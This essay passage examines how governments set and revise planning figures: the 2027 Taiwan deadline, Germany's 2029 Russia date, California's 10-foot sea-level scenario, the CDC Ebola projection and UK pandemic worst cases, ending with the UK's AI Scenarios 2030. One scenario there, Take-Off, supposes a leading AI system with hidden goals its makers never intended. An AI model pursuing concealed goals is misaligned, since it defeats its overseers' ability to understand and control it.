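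Beijing accused Davidson of exaggerating the threat to inflate US defence spending. Minutes before his warning, he had told Sullivan that he needed the full $4.6 billion for the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, a programme to strengthen American forces in the region. That gave him a reason to stress urgency, but it isn't evidence that he doubted his own warning. Two weeks later, his nominated successor, Admiral John Aquilino, offered no timeline and told senators to ask Davidson where his assessment came from (UPI, 2021). However, the South China Morning Post headline *China's ability to invade Taiwan 'much closer than most think'* shows that Aquilino was not playing down the danger.

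In February 2023, CIA director William Burns gave 2027 a more definite meaning when he said that President Xi Jinping had instructed the Chinese military to be ready by then to invade Taiwan. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. Many people still took his statement as a timetable. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, contrasts that interpretation with the latest official assessment. China has never publicly confirmed the order.

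Leaving aside an attack by an unready army, the two claims combine as follows:

P(attack by 2027) = P(ready by 2027) × P(leaders order an attack, given that they are ready).

If there were a 60% chance that China will be ready to attack, and a 10% chance that it would decide to attack if ready, the chance of an attack would be 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can be fairly confident that China will be ready and still think an attack unlikely. A count of new landing ships is much stronger evidence about China's readiness than about whether it will decide to attack.

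American planners adopted 2027 as a deadline. World Journal's Chinese-language news report *美軍司令：解放軍2027犯台預警仍有效 美強化印太部署* says the six years after Davidson's testimony became an important basis for US defence budgets and strategy in the Pacific. General Ronald Clark, who helped prepare that testimony and now commands the US Army in the Pacific, confirmed in October 2026 that his command was still working towards 2027. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reports that he called the date a deadline for preparedness, not a forecast of war. To meet it, the army has been rotating troops, equipment and supplies through the island chains closest to China.

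Taiwan has also adopted 2027 as a deadline. *Washington už nevěří na invazi na Tchaj-wan v roce 2027*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz, reports that President Lai Ching-te wants the island's forces to reach a high level of combat readiness by then. Taiwan's defence budget for 2026 is 949.5 billion Taiwan dollars, or 3.32% of GDP. A separate investment plan provides another 1.25 trillion between 2026 and 2033, and the stock of anti-ship missiles should pass 1,800 by early 2029. The deadline gives Taiwan a reason to begin quickly, but much of this money and equipment will arrive after 2027, so the government is clearly preparing for a longer danger.

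In their latest annual assessment, published in March by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), US intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. They described the Chinese military's progress as steady but uneven, and said that Chinese officials recognise the high risk of failure in an amphibious invasion. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). Both assessments can be right, because China can prepare to be able to win a war by 2027 without planning to invade that year.

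By October, unnamed US officials considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives two main reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has delayed military preparations and left only two active members on the seven-seat commission that runs the armed forces. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. The officials said Xi had not withdrawn the 2027 readiness goal.

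The Washington Times (2026) reported that some China specialists reject the March assessment and think the agencies were wrong to assert that the Chinese military "does not plan an assault on Taiwan by 2027". That wording misstates the assessment, which concerned the intentions of China's leaders and said that the military is still developing plans to take Taiwan by force. The specialists may still be right about Xi's intentions, which foreign agencies can only infer.

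OODA Loop's *China Isn’t Planning to Invade Taiwan in 2027, U.S. Concludes* summarises the claim that the date was useful because the looming deadline led Washington and Taipei to sharpen their strategies and invest in weapons. It is hard to tell how much of that investment the date caused, since Chinese military exercises and shipbuilding gave both governments reasons to spend anyway. The date has not settled every decision. Since May 2026, President Trump has held off approving a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, describing it as a "negotiating chip".

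Planning around a close deadline has drawbacks that are hard to measure. It favours weapons that can arrive in time, even if slower projects would provide better protection in the 2030s. Clark says the army is still deciding how to divide its money between sophisticated systems and cheaper ones that manufacturers can produce in large numbers. People could also relax too soon once the date passes. The officials who doubt an invasion before 2028 think Beijing may look increasingly to force after that if Lai's party wins again, so a quiet 2027 would not show that the danger had passed. Clark says his command will continue to strengthen its forces beyond 2027.

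### Germany and the year 2029

Germany's 2029 date for military readiness began as the early end of a range. In early 2024 the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that Russia might attack a NATO country in five to eight years, but that he could not predict whether or when it would. In April General Carsten Breuer, Germany's highest-ranking soldier, also spoke of a threat in five to eight years and concluded that Germany had to be ready in 2029. *Would Russia Attack NATO and, If So, When?*, Simon Saradzhyan's survey of such estimates for Russia Matters, converts the range to 2029–2032.

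The bed formula can justify choosing the earliest year in the range. Suppose Russia were equally likely to become ready in each of the four years. Preparing for 2030 instead of 2029 would leave a 25% chance of being too late. If Germany considers each year of lateness nine times as bad as each year of unnecessary readiness, the formula allows only a 10% chance of being late. Germany should therefore prepare for 2029, even though there is a 75% chance that Russia becomes ready later.

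Breuer has given several reasons for the estimate. He said in DW's *Germany neither at peace nor war with Russia* that Russia was repairing or building 1,500 battle tanks a year. According to Rogers and Gasper (2026), writing on Germany's new military concept, he also expects that by 2029 Russia will have completed its build-up and the results of important elections will be known. The tanks add to Russia's ability to attack, and the elections presumably affect its opportunity to do so, since their results could change how united NATO is.

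Other agencies have reached different dates, partly because they had different wars in mind. Saradzhyan's survey includes these estimates from 2025:

| Source of the estimate | Type of attack | When Russia could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Danish military intelligence | Local war with one neighbour | Six months after fighting in Ukraine stops or freezes |
| Danish military intelligence | Regional war around the Baltic Sea | Two years after |
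| Danish military intelligence | Large-scale attack on Europe, if the US stays out | Five years after |
| Baltic officials | Limited operation against the Baltic states | Two to three years after the war in Ukraine |
| Baltic officials | Large-scale war | Seven to ten years after |
| International Institute for Strategic Studies | Significant challenge to NATO, particularly in the Baltic states | As early as 2027 |
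| German foreign intelligence | Large-scale conventional war | By 2030 |
| Norwegian intelligence | Not specified | Five to ten years "at the earliest" |

The Danish and Baltic estimates are measured from the end of the fighting in Ukraine, so the dates they give move a year later for every year the war continues, while a fixed date stays the same. In May 2025 *The Economist* reported that German intelligence still expected Russia to need five to eight years, which by then meant 2030–2033. The magazine may have been repeating the older estimate, but if the estimate was current, the range had moved a year later while Germany's planning date had not changed.

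New evidence can also lead officials to expect an attack sooner. US officials used to think President Putin would not provoke a NATO country while he was still fighting in Ukraine. Soha's *Tướng Quân đội Đức*, a Vietnamese report based on the *Wall Street Journal*, says they changed their minds in early 2026 and now believe he might test the alliance at any time between that autumn and 2029. The test could be anything from a cyber attack to a limited invasion on the alliance's eastern flank. It would need far fewer forces than the large-scale war in most of the later estimates.

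By May 2026 Breuer had stopped mentioning a range. European Pravda's *Germany says Russia could be ready to attack NATO by 2029* (2026) reports that he told a German newspaper that Russian rearmament, recruitment and politics "all point to one possible date of a Russian attack on NATO: 2029," though he said an attack could come earlier. In June Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the German army, told Politico that the date was "NATO-agreed intelligence" and not a German timeline. He said all 32 members agree that Russia "might have the capability" to invade one of them in 2029, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'It's NATO-agreed intelligence'*. A government that expects Russia to be ready in 2032 could accept that wording, so the agreement is weaker evidence for 2029 than it sounds.

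News reports have presented a possible attack as certain. Focus.ua's *Войны выигрываются солдатами*, a Russian-language article about a speech by Breuer, opens by reporting that Russia will attack a NATO country by 2029. Further down, it gives the version in Germany's plans, saying that the German military assumes Moscow may be capable of a large-scale attack from 2029.

Germany published a summary of its first military strategy since the Second World War in April 2026. According to *Γερμανός στρατηγός*, a report on the Greek site Insider.gr, the strategy starts from the estimate of the Russian threat. It calls for the armed forces to strengthen their capabilities by 2029 and seek technological superiority by 2035 and beyond. Breuer had already ordered them to be fully operational by 2029. *SMRTNA PRETNJA NEMAČKOJ, HITAN APEL BUNDESVERA!*, a report in the Serbian tabloid Kurir, lists the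 priorities as air defence, long-range precision weapons, electronic warfare and ammunition.

The money became available in March 2025, when Germany's parliament amended the constitution to exempt defence spending above 1% of GDP from the limit on government borrowing. The amendment does not mention 2029 and will not expire if the estimate changes. Germany had other reasons to spend more, including the war in Ukraine and pressure from Trump.

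Those who dispute the warning mostly doubt that Russia intends to attack NATO. Saradzhyan cites John Foreman, a former British defence attaché in Moscow, who wrote that Russia will not attack, and Admiral Tony Radakin, who said the same while he was head of the British armed forces. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff was equally certain. Putin and his spokesman also deny any such plan, but Russian officials denied that Russia would invade Ukraine just days before it did. A German planner could accept Radakin's judgement and still prepare for 2029, since Radakin may be right partly because NATO is preparing.

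A firm date gives the armed forces and their suppliers a common deadline, and it helps governments explain the cost. Saradzhyan thinks the repeated public warnings are clearly meant to build support for higher taxes or cuts to social programmes. Officials therefore have an incentive to keep the date simple and close, even if they all believe it.

Martin Jäger, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, warns in Adnkronos' *Germany* (2025) that Germans cannot relax on the assumption that Russia will not attack before 2029, because they are "already under fire". Kurir reports that the German authorities recorded 165 suspected cases of sabotage and 747 incidents with suspicious drones near military sites and critical infrastructure in 2026. Not all of these will turn out to be Russian, but a power company that treats 2029 as the start of the danger would neglect the threats it already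 faces.

### California's 10 feet

California's extreme figure came from marine ice-cliff instability, a theory about how the Antarctic ice sheet might collapse. Floating ice shelves hold back many of the glaciers behind them. In a warmer climate, meltwater can collect on a shelf, force its cracks open and break it apart. If this exposes an ice cliff more than about 100 metres high, the cliff may collapse under its own weight and expose another behind it. Where the ground slopes down inland, the new cliff can be taller still.

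In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard added the process to a model of the ice sheet and published the results in *Nature*. They found that with very high emissions, Antarctica alone could raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100. The following year US government scientists added an extreme scenario of 2.5 metres (8.2 feet) of global sea-level rise from all causes.

The figure for California was higher because of gravity. The Antarctic ice sheet is so massive that it pulls the surrounding ocean towards it. When the ice melts, the pull weakens and water moves towards the northern hemisphere. Each foot of global sea-level rise from West Antarctica therefore produces about 1.25 feet on the Californian coast. A panel of scientists advising the state called its extreme scenario H++ and put it at about 10 feet of sea-level rise in San Francisco by 2100.

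The California Ocean Protection Council, which advises state agencies on the coast, included H++ in its 2018 guidance. For San Francisco in 2100 under high emissions, the guidance gave 3.4 feet of sea-level rise as the top of the likely range and 6.9 feet as a level with a 1-in-200 chance. Nobody had calculated a probability for H++, and the guidance listed none, but H++ appeared in the next column, so a reader could easily assume it was the next step on the same scale, perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance.

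The council reserved the 10-foot H++ scenario only for projects that would be very hard to adapt later and whose failure would endanger the public or the environment, such as large power plants, wastewater works and toxic waste sites. The California Coastal Commission, which controls development along most of the state's ocean coast, adopted the same approach for its permits. Applicants could study what 10 feet of water would do to a site without building a 10-foot defence. They might instead choose higher ground or leave room to raise a wall later.

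This limited use gave the main benefit of an extreme figure at low cost, whereas building to that figure would have been expensive. The amount of earth in a simple embankment with sloping sides and a narrow top grows roughly with the square of its height. Not counting the extra height for tides and storms, an embankment against 10 feet of sea-level rise needs about 2.3 times as much earth as one against 6.6 feet.

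The evidence for H++ weakened within a few years. In 2019 Tamsin Edwards and colleagues showed that DeConto and Pollard's model could reproduce past sea levels without ice-cliff collapse. In 2021 DeConto and his colleagues still included cliff collapse, but their central estimate of Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions was about a third of a metre. US government scientists dropped their 2.5-metre scenario in 2022 because they no longer considered it plausible by 2100.

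California followed in June 2024, when the council left H++ out of its updated guidance. The council had planned to update the guidance at least every five years, and this version was about a year late. Its highest scenario is now 6.6 feet of sea level rise by 2100 and nearly 12 feet by 2150, so the owner of a site that will hold toxic waste for centuries still has to consider a 10-foot rise, but after 2100.

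The scheduled review made it easier to withdraw H++. No official had to propose cutting the safety margin for power plants, because the council was replacing every figure in the table and could cite the federal scientists' decision. H++ was also mainly used to test new projects, so contractors were not already building a wall to that height. The US Army's 2027 deadline for Taiwan has no comparable review. The intelligence agencies reassess China's intentions every year, but the army did not have to reconsider the deadline after their March 2026 assessment.

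Even in California, the council's decision did not update every document that used the old figure. The Coastal Commission had to revise its own guidance in November 2024. A 2023 state law gives coastal local governments until 2034 to complete their sea-level plans.

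## How planning figures are tested and revised

California withdrew its 10-foot figure 76 years before the date it referred to, because scientists had found weaknesses in the theory behind it. People more often wait to see whether the event happens, which is a poor way to test a figure for a single unlikely event. If 2027 passes without an attack on Taiwan, for example, some people will say the warnings were false. The test is even worse when a warning led governments to act, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

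### What a quiet decade can show

Suppose officials estimate that a dam has a 1% chance of failing in any year. Ten years without a failure would do little to show whether the true rate is 1% or 0.1%. The chance of going ten years without a failure is about 90% (0.99¹⁰) at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to only 52%.

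A whole register of risks is easier to test than a single risk. Fifty independent scenarios, each with a 1% annual chance, should produce about five events in ten years. The chance of seeing none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If each scenario's annual chance is 0.1%, the chance of seeing none is 61%. After a decade without any events, someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore be about 99% sure of the lower one.

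| Events in ten years | Probability if all fifty ratings of 1% are right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| One | 3% |
| Two to nine | 93% |
| Ten or more | 3% |

The test would detect a tenfold exaggeration but could easily miss a twofold one. If the true chance of each scenario were 0.5% a year, two or more events would still occur 71% of the time.

The scenarios also have to be independent. A pandemic can cause staff shortages and break supply chains, so several entries in a register may occur together or not at all. If all fifty depended on one cause, there would again be a 90% chance of a decade with none of them, so such a decade would be weak evidence.

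Officials must also decide beforehand what counts as an event. The 2017 edition of the UK's National Risk Register listed pandemic influenza and, separately, an emerging infectious disease that might kill up to 100 people. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. An assessor could score that as a success for the influenza entry or a serious failure for the emerging disease entry.

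A similar test works for planning figures if their makers state a quantile. The order for 1,384 hospital beds matched the 90th percentile of demand, so demand should exceed 1,384 beds in about one winter in ten. Even if the figure is right, there is a 12% chance that demand won't exceed it in any of 20 winters.

### The projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases

In the summer of 2014, as Ebola spread through Liberia and Sierra Leone, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a spreadsheet model to estimate how many people might catch it. The model, described by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, divided patients into those in treatment units, those at home with precautions and safe burial, and those at home without effective isolation. In the model, a patient without effective isolation infected 0.3 other people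 a day for six days, or 1.8 in all. The total was 0.12 for a patient in a treatment unit and 0.18 for one at home with precautions.

For Liberia, the model started with 10% of patients in treatment units, 8% at home with precautions and 82% not isolated. Each patient therefore infected 1.5 others on average, and the epidemic grew. With 25% in treatment units and 45% at home with precautions, the average fell to 0.65 and the epidemic shrank, so the CDC set a target of isolating about 70% of patients.

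The modellers also extrapolated the existing trend to 20 January 2015, "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior", and got 550,000 reported cases. Multiplying this by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases gave about 1.4 million. The 2.5 came from comparing the number of beds that the model implied were in use on 28 August with experts' estimates of the actual number. Meltzer and colleagues warned that the experts might not have allowed for patients turned away from full units, and that the factor could change over time.

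The paper also suggested that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, although its own ran for almost five. It added that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" once governments carried out the measures they had just announced.

Small changes in the growth rate make a large difference over nearly four months. Reported cases would have to double about every 18 days to rise from the projected 8,000 at the end of September to 550,000 by 20 January. If they doubled every 25 days, the total would be about 180,000.

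The projection helped to shape the American response. According to the USAID Office of Inspector General (2018), the State Department and USAID requested $1.3 billion to control the outbreak, including $756 million for treatment units and community care centres. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, a retrospective by the CDC's modellers (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues), describes the initial estimates as a worst-case scenario. In 2014 the modellers had presented them as a projection of current trends, not as a worst case in which those trends deteriorated.

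By the end of the epidemic, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported about 24,799 cases, so the projection of 550,000 reported cases was about 22 times too high as a forecast. The 1.4 million figure is about 49 times the final count of 28,610 reported cases, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 1.4 million included unreported cases and the final count included Guinea.

The total also hides opposite errors. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares reported cases with the original projection for 27 December 2014:

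| Country | Projected without further action | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

In Sierra Leone, the epidemic outgrew the no-action projection even though a large response was under way.

### How much of the gap the response explains

The projection assumed no further action, but governments and communities acted. The difference between the projection and the actual outcome therefore doesn't prove that the projection was wrong. To test it, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the response.

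Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, tested how much of the gap between projected and reported Ebola cases in Liberia isolation could explain. The original model had projected 23,000 reported cases by 31 October 2014, but the country reported 6,525, about 16,500 fewer. They refitted the model to the newer data, then reran it as if nobody had been in isolation after 23 September. This added 9,097 cases, or 55% of the gap. Removing only the treatment units added 2,244 cases, or 14%.

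Even the 55% is not all due to foreign aid, because the model's community category included safe burials and families keeping their distance from the sick. The estimate also came from the CDC's own model, so it depends on that model's assumptions about how Ebola spreads. The refitted model projected only about 15,300 cases without isolation, which suggests that the original projection would have been too high even if there had been no response.

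Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) offer a reason in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*. National totals seemed to grow exponentially, but outbreaks within individual districts usually slowed after a few rounds of infection. More than 70% of transmission may have occurred within immediate and extended families. An infected person soon runs out of relatives to infect, even when almost everyone else in the country is still susceptible. In the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large intervention.

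Researchers can represent such growth with the equation

new cases per day = r × Cᵖ,

where C is the number of cases so far, r sets the speed and p lies between 0 and 1. When p is 1, growth is exponential. Suppose an outbreak has 100 cases and is adding five a day:

| Time from the start | Cases if p = 1 | Cases if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | about 200 | about 180 |
| 20 weeks | about 110,000 | about 2,000 |

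These curves are hard to distinguish with only two weeks of data. The CDC had checked its model over roughly that period, and its estimates were 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. That result was good evidence that the model could forecast two weeks ahead, but only weak evidence for its five-month forecast.

The timing also limits how much of the decline in cases can be attributed to the new treatment units. According to the CDC, weekly cases in Liberia peaked in mid-September, about when the US government announced its plan. The American military later built 11 treatment units there. They treated 28 patients in total, and nine of the units never had a patient, according to a *New York Times* investigation reported by Stars and Stripes. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* reports that the UN's target of two beds for every suspected or confirmed case was met in January 2015,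 when cases were already falling in most areas.

Units that opened earlier probably did more. In Lofa County in northern Liberia, transmission declined at the same time as the local treatment centre expanded. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* estimates that the share of patients seeking care roughly doubled during the outbreak, and that each of them infected 62% fewer people because of isolation. People's behaviour mattered too. In *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County*, a model included the county's extra beds but no change in behaviour, and half of its simulations reached at least 13,411 cases by 1 November, far more than the county had. Adding a gradual increase in public awareness gave an excellent fit. But an extra adjustable factor will usually improve a fit, so this result doesn't show exactly how much awareness contributed.

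*Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, by Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues, estimated that additional beds prevented 56,600 cases by early February 2015. The estimate falls to 29,200 if only 40% of cases were reported and rises to 148,000 if 80% were. It is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that behaviour would have changed even without the beds. On any of these figures, Sierra Leone without the beds would have had many more cases than the CDC projected.

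The gap between projection and outcome is a poor measure of what a response achieved. The response in Liberia accounts for perhaps half of a huge gap, while Sierra Leone had no gap even though the response there may have prevented tens of thousands of cases.

The CDC's modellers say the most important message was the need to act quickly. In one of their scenarios, starting to isolate more patients on 23 October instead of 23 September raised the peak from 1,335 to 4,178 new cases a day. Chowell and colleagues, who criticise the exponential models, agree that the dire estimates probably helped bring about a strong international response. But the estimated effect of delay depends on the same assumption about growth. If cases double every 18 days, a 30-day delay triples them almost by definition. There is still a strong argument for speed, because Kucharski and colleagues estimated that introducing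 Sierra Leone's beds four weeks earlier would have prevented another 12,500 cases, increasing the total prevented by about a fifth.

In January 2015 the CDC reduced its correction factor for unreported cases to 1.5 in Liberia and 2 in Sierra Leone, because reporting had improved. It also issued new projections for 20 March, including 15,700 reported cases in Sierra Leone if nothing further changed. The country's total at the end of the epidemic was about 14,100.

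### Swine flu and the fall from 65,000

The British government revised its worst case much faster during the swine flu pandemic of 2009. On 16 July officials gave a worst case of 65,000 deaths in the UK. They assumed that up to 30% of about 62 million people would fall ill and that up to 0.35% of those would die. In early September they lowered the fatality rate to 0.1% and the worst case to 19,000. In October they cut the worst case to 1,000, and 457 people eventually died.

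Most of the early uncertainty was about how many people had been infected. A fatality rate is deaths divided by cases, and doctors notice deaths more reliably than mild infections. If 100 people have died and doctors know of 20,000 cases, the rate appears to be 0.5%. If blood tests then show that 500,000 people caught the virus, the rate is 0.02%. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* points out that the UK had no such survey data until September 2009, after the first wave. The lack of this data is partly why the July figure was high.

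A worst-case figure should exceed the outcome most of the time, as the October figure did by a factor of about two. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* called the warnings of 65,000 deaths "far too pessimistic", but a better criticism of the July figure is how people heard about it. Dame Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales who reviewed the response, noted that newspapers had reported it in rather alarmist headlines.

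The response took longer to change than the planning figure. *The 2009 influenza pandemic* (Hine, 2010) reports that several contributors recalled how difficult it was to move from a plan for a severe pandemic to a more proportionate response. Officials kept testing suspected cases, tracing their contacts and giving them preventive drugs for longer than may have been useful. Hine also heard that these measures had maintained public confidence and may have slowed the initial spread.

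Much of the money also could not be recovered. Williams (2010) reports that the pandemic cost the public sector £1.2 billion, including about £655 million for vaccine deals and stockpiles in anticipation of a flu epidemic. One of the government's two main vaccine contracts had no break clause, so officials could not simply cancel the remaining doses when the worst-case figure fell. Hine still judged the response "proportionate and effective". That is consistent with the bed example, where unused capacity did not prove that the order was a mistake.

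### Four thousand deaths a day

In October 2020, British officials had newer evidence but showed the public an older projection. On 31 October, Boris Johnson announced a second national lockdown for England, and his scientific advisers presented a chart of possible Covid deaths over the winter. One line, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, peaked at more than 4,000 deaths a day in December. Scenarios from three other groups peaked lower.

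The scenarios were about three weeks old and assumed no new restrictions. The highest one implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the beginning of November, when the UK was recording between 200 and 300. The Cambridge group had since produced lower estimates. Comparing the first three weeks of the highest scenario with recorded deaths would have shown before the press conference that it was too high.

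On 5 November the UK Statistics Authority objected that the government had not promptly published the data and assumptions behind its figures. It warned that this could confuse the public and undermine confidence. The government also corrected a six-week projection on another slide, reducing the upper end of its range from about 1,500 deaths a day to 1,000.

Deaths exceeded 1,000 a day in January 2021, despite the lockdown, after a more contagious variant had spread. This doesn't vindicate the projection of 4,000 a day, which came from a model without that variant. But the projection's weakness doesn't show that the lockdown was unnecessary, because the government had other reasons to act, including rising hospital admissions. Officials made the stronger projections easier for critics to dismiss by displaying the weakest one.

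### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It found that officials had relied too heavily on one scenario, an influenza pandemic, and that the 2011 strategy was outdated and too inflexible for a coronavirus.

The Inquiry's second main criticism was that officials had planned to cope with the effects of a disease and had given too little thought to stopping it. The worst-case scenario made this mistake easier to make because it left out the effects of any response. Leaving them out is a sensible way to find out how much harm a response needs to prevent. But if planners treat the resulting deaths as something to manage rather than prevent, they will arrange mortuary space and neglect testing, contact tracing and border controls.

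Hine had identified a related problem 14 years earlier. She thought it would be unsatisfactory for the national plan to imply that responders could cope with many thousands more deaths than they had the equipment to handle. She asked ministers to decide by December 2010 how many deaths to plan for. She also wanted the government's chief scientific adviser to convene a group to review how officials calculated their scenarios. The 2011 strategy, which stayed in force until Covid-19 arrived, kept 750,000 deaths as the national worst case and gave local planners a lower figure to plan for.

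The influenza plans were of some use against coronavirus. Officials had drafted emergency legislation for a flu pandemic, and it became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act of 2020. A plan for one disease can help with another when it covers things both require, such as legal powers and staff cover.

The Inquiry recommended replacing the single worst case with a wider range of scenarios that cover prevention, long-term risks and how emergencies combine. It also called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and regular use of "red teams", outsiders who challenge official plans. The government responded in January 2025 and that autumn held a national exercise called Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. Officials also began to revise individual risks as evidence changed instead of waiting for the next full assessment.

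By 2023 the National Risk Register no longer named influenza in its worst case for a respiratory pandemic, but the figures had changed little. It described up to 840,000 deaths and 1.34 million people needing hospital treatment. Applying the influenza plan's rates of illness and death to 67 million people gives almost exactly that number of deaths. Guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published also assumed that up to 4% of the sick would need hospital care, which gives the 1.34 million. In its guide to the 2026 register, the government still defends using reasonable worst cases. Leaving the disease unnamed allows for more kinds of pandemic, but one set of rates still cannot show how a slow-spreading virus would differ from a fast one.

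### The evidence for the remedies

The National Audit Office's *Managing uncertainty* (2023) advises officials to look for the option that performs best across a range of plausible scenarios, rather than in the central case. It cites England's Covid-19 vaccination programme, whose managers tested their plans against different levels of supply and uptake. The guide draws on audits of programmes, but it does not compare programmes that used the method with similar ones that didn't.

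In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported experiments in which experts worked through detailed scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. The experts came to find many of the scenarios more likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. A set of vivid scenarios without probabilities could have the same effect on officials.

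Stating probabilities has better support. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that events occurred about as often as the analysts' probabilities implied. When the analysts erred, they were mostly too cautious. Nobody could have run this check on words such as "may" or "plausible". However, most of the forecasts concerned near-term events, so the results don't show that anyone can tell a 1% annual risk from a 0.1% one, as a risk register requires.

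The risk-communication consultant Sandman (2004) argues in *Worst Case Scenarios* that people usually cope well with honest information about both how bad an event would be and how unlikely it is. He cites research by the National Institute for Chemical Studies in which neighbours of chemical plants thought an accident less likely after hearing about the worst case and the emergency plans. One study of chemical plants is weak evidence about how people would react to pandemics or wars, but it counts against the fear officials sometimes have that publishing a worst case with its probability will make the public panic.

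Experience is the main argument for giving each figure a named owner and an expiry date. California's scheduled review helped to remove the 10-foot scenario, whereas the UK's influenza strategy of November 2011 was still in force when Covid-19 arrived just over eight years later. A date alone isn't enough, since Hine set a deadline for a revision and the revision kept the worst case. The right interval also varies by hazard. Five years may suit sea-level rise, but the worst case for swine flu fell by 98% in about three months. The National Audit Office recommends assigning responsibility for reducing particular uncertainties and setting a timetable for key decisions. It also suggests writing flexibility into contracts, which would have helped with the surplus vaccine in 2009.

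Assumption-based planning sets both dates and conditions for revising a plan. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for the US Army and published a guide in 1993. Planners list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that could fail and would ruin the plan if they did. For each one, they choose signposts, observable signs that the assumption is failing. They then plan shaping actions to keep the assumption true or make it true, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

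The vulnerable assumption in the Ebola response was that cases in Liberia would keep doubling every 15 to 20 days. Three consecutive weeks of slower growth might have served as a signpost, and building treatment units in stages would have been a hedge. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* found that a simple curve fitted to data up to 23 October 2014 already showed that exponential growth in Liberia was over. Planners watching for this signpost could then have stopped building some of the 11 American units and moved staff or money to Sierra Leone, where weekly cases did not peak until November.

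The right signpost is easy to choose in hindsight. In October 2014, a pause in reported cases could also have meant that overwhelmed health workers had stopped counting. Most published support for assumption-based planning comes from worked examples and users' accounts, not comparisons with other methods.

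## AI capability scenarios in government planning

Officials planning for artificial intelligence (AI) have no earlier cases to learn from, unlike Britain's pandemic planners, who had four influenza pandemics. AI systems also change faster than most government plans do. Several governments have therefore turned to scenarios of what AI might be able to do by 2030. The main British set is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026. The office, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the scenarios with the technology department and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

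### Six uncertainties and five scenarios

The office picked six uncertainties that it considered especially important, and scored each from 1 to 5.

| Uncertainty | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows, and AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries control the best systems | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
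| Security | AI often acts in unintended ways, and misuse is severe | AI acts as intended and stays under human control |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks | AI runs throughout the economy with wide autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers | AI mostly replaces them |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to conflict and disrupted supplies | Rivals agree on shared standards |

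Each scenario is a different combination of scores.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows after 2028 and AI disrupts less than people expected. Open Frontier has the same slowdown, but anyone, including criminals, can download systems nearly as good as the best. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people stay involved in most of the work. AI can also do most of those tasks in Transformation Economy, where people lose much of the work. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, and the leading system has hidden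 goals that its makers never intended.

The office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, and readers can't work it out from the set. Six scales with five levels each allow 15,625 combinations. For its first set, in 2023, the office used only the two extremes of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new set keeps the same method and many of the same themes. In three of its five scenarios, AI at least matches most people at most cognitive tasks, but that doesn't mean the chance of such AI is 60%. The count reflects what the designers found useful to compare, just as RCP8.5's percentile reflected which climate scenarios researchers had published.

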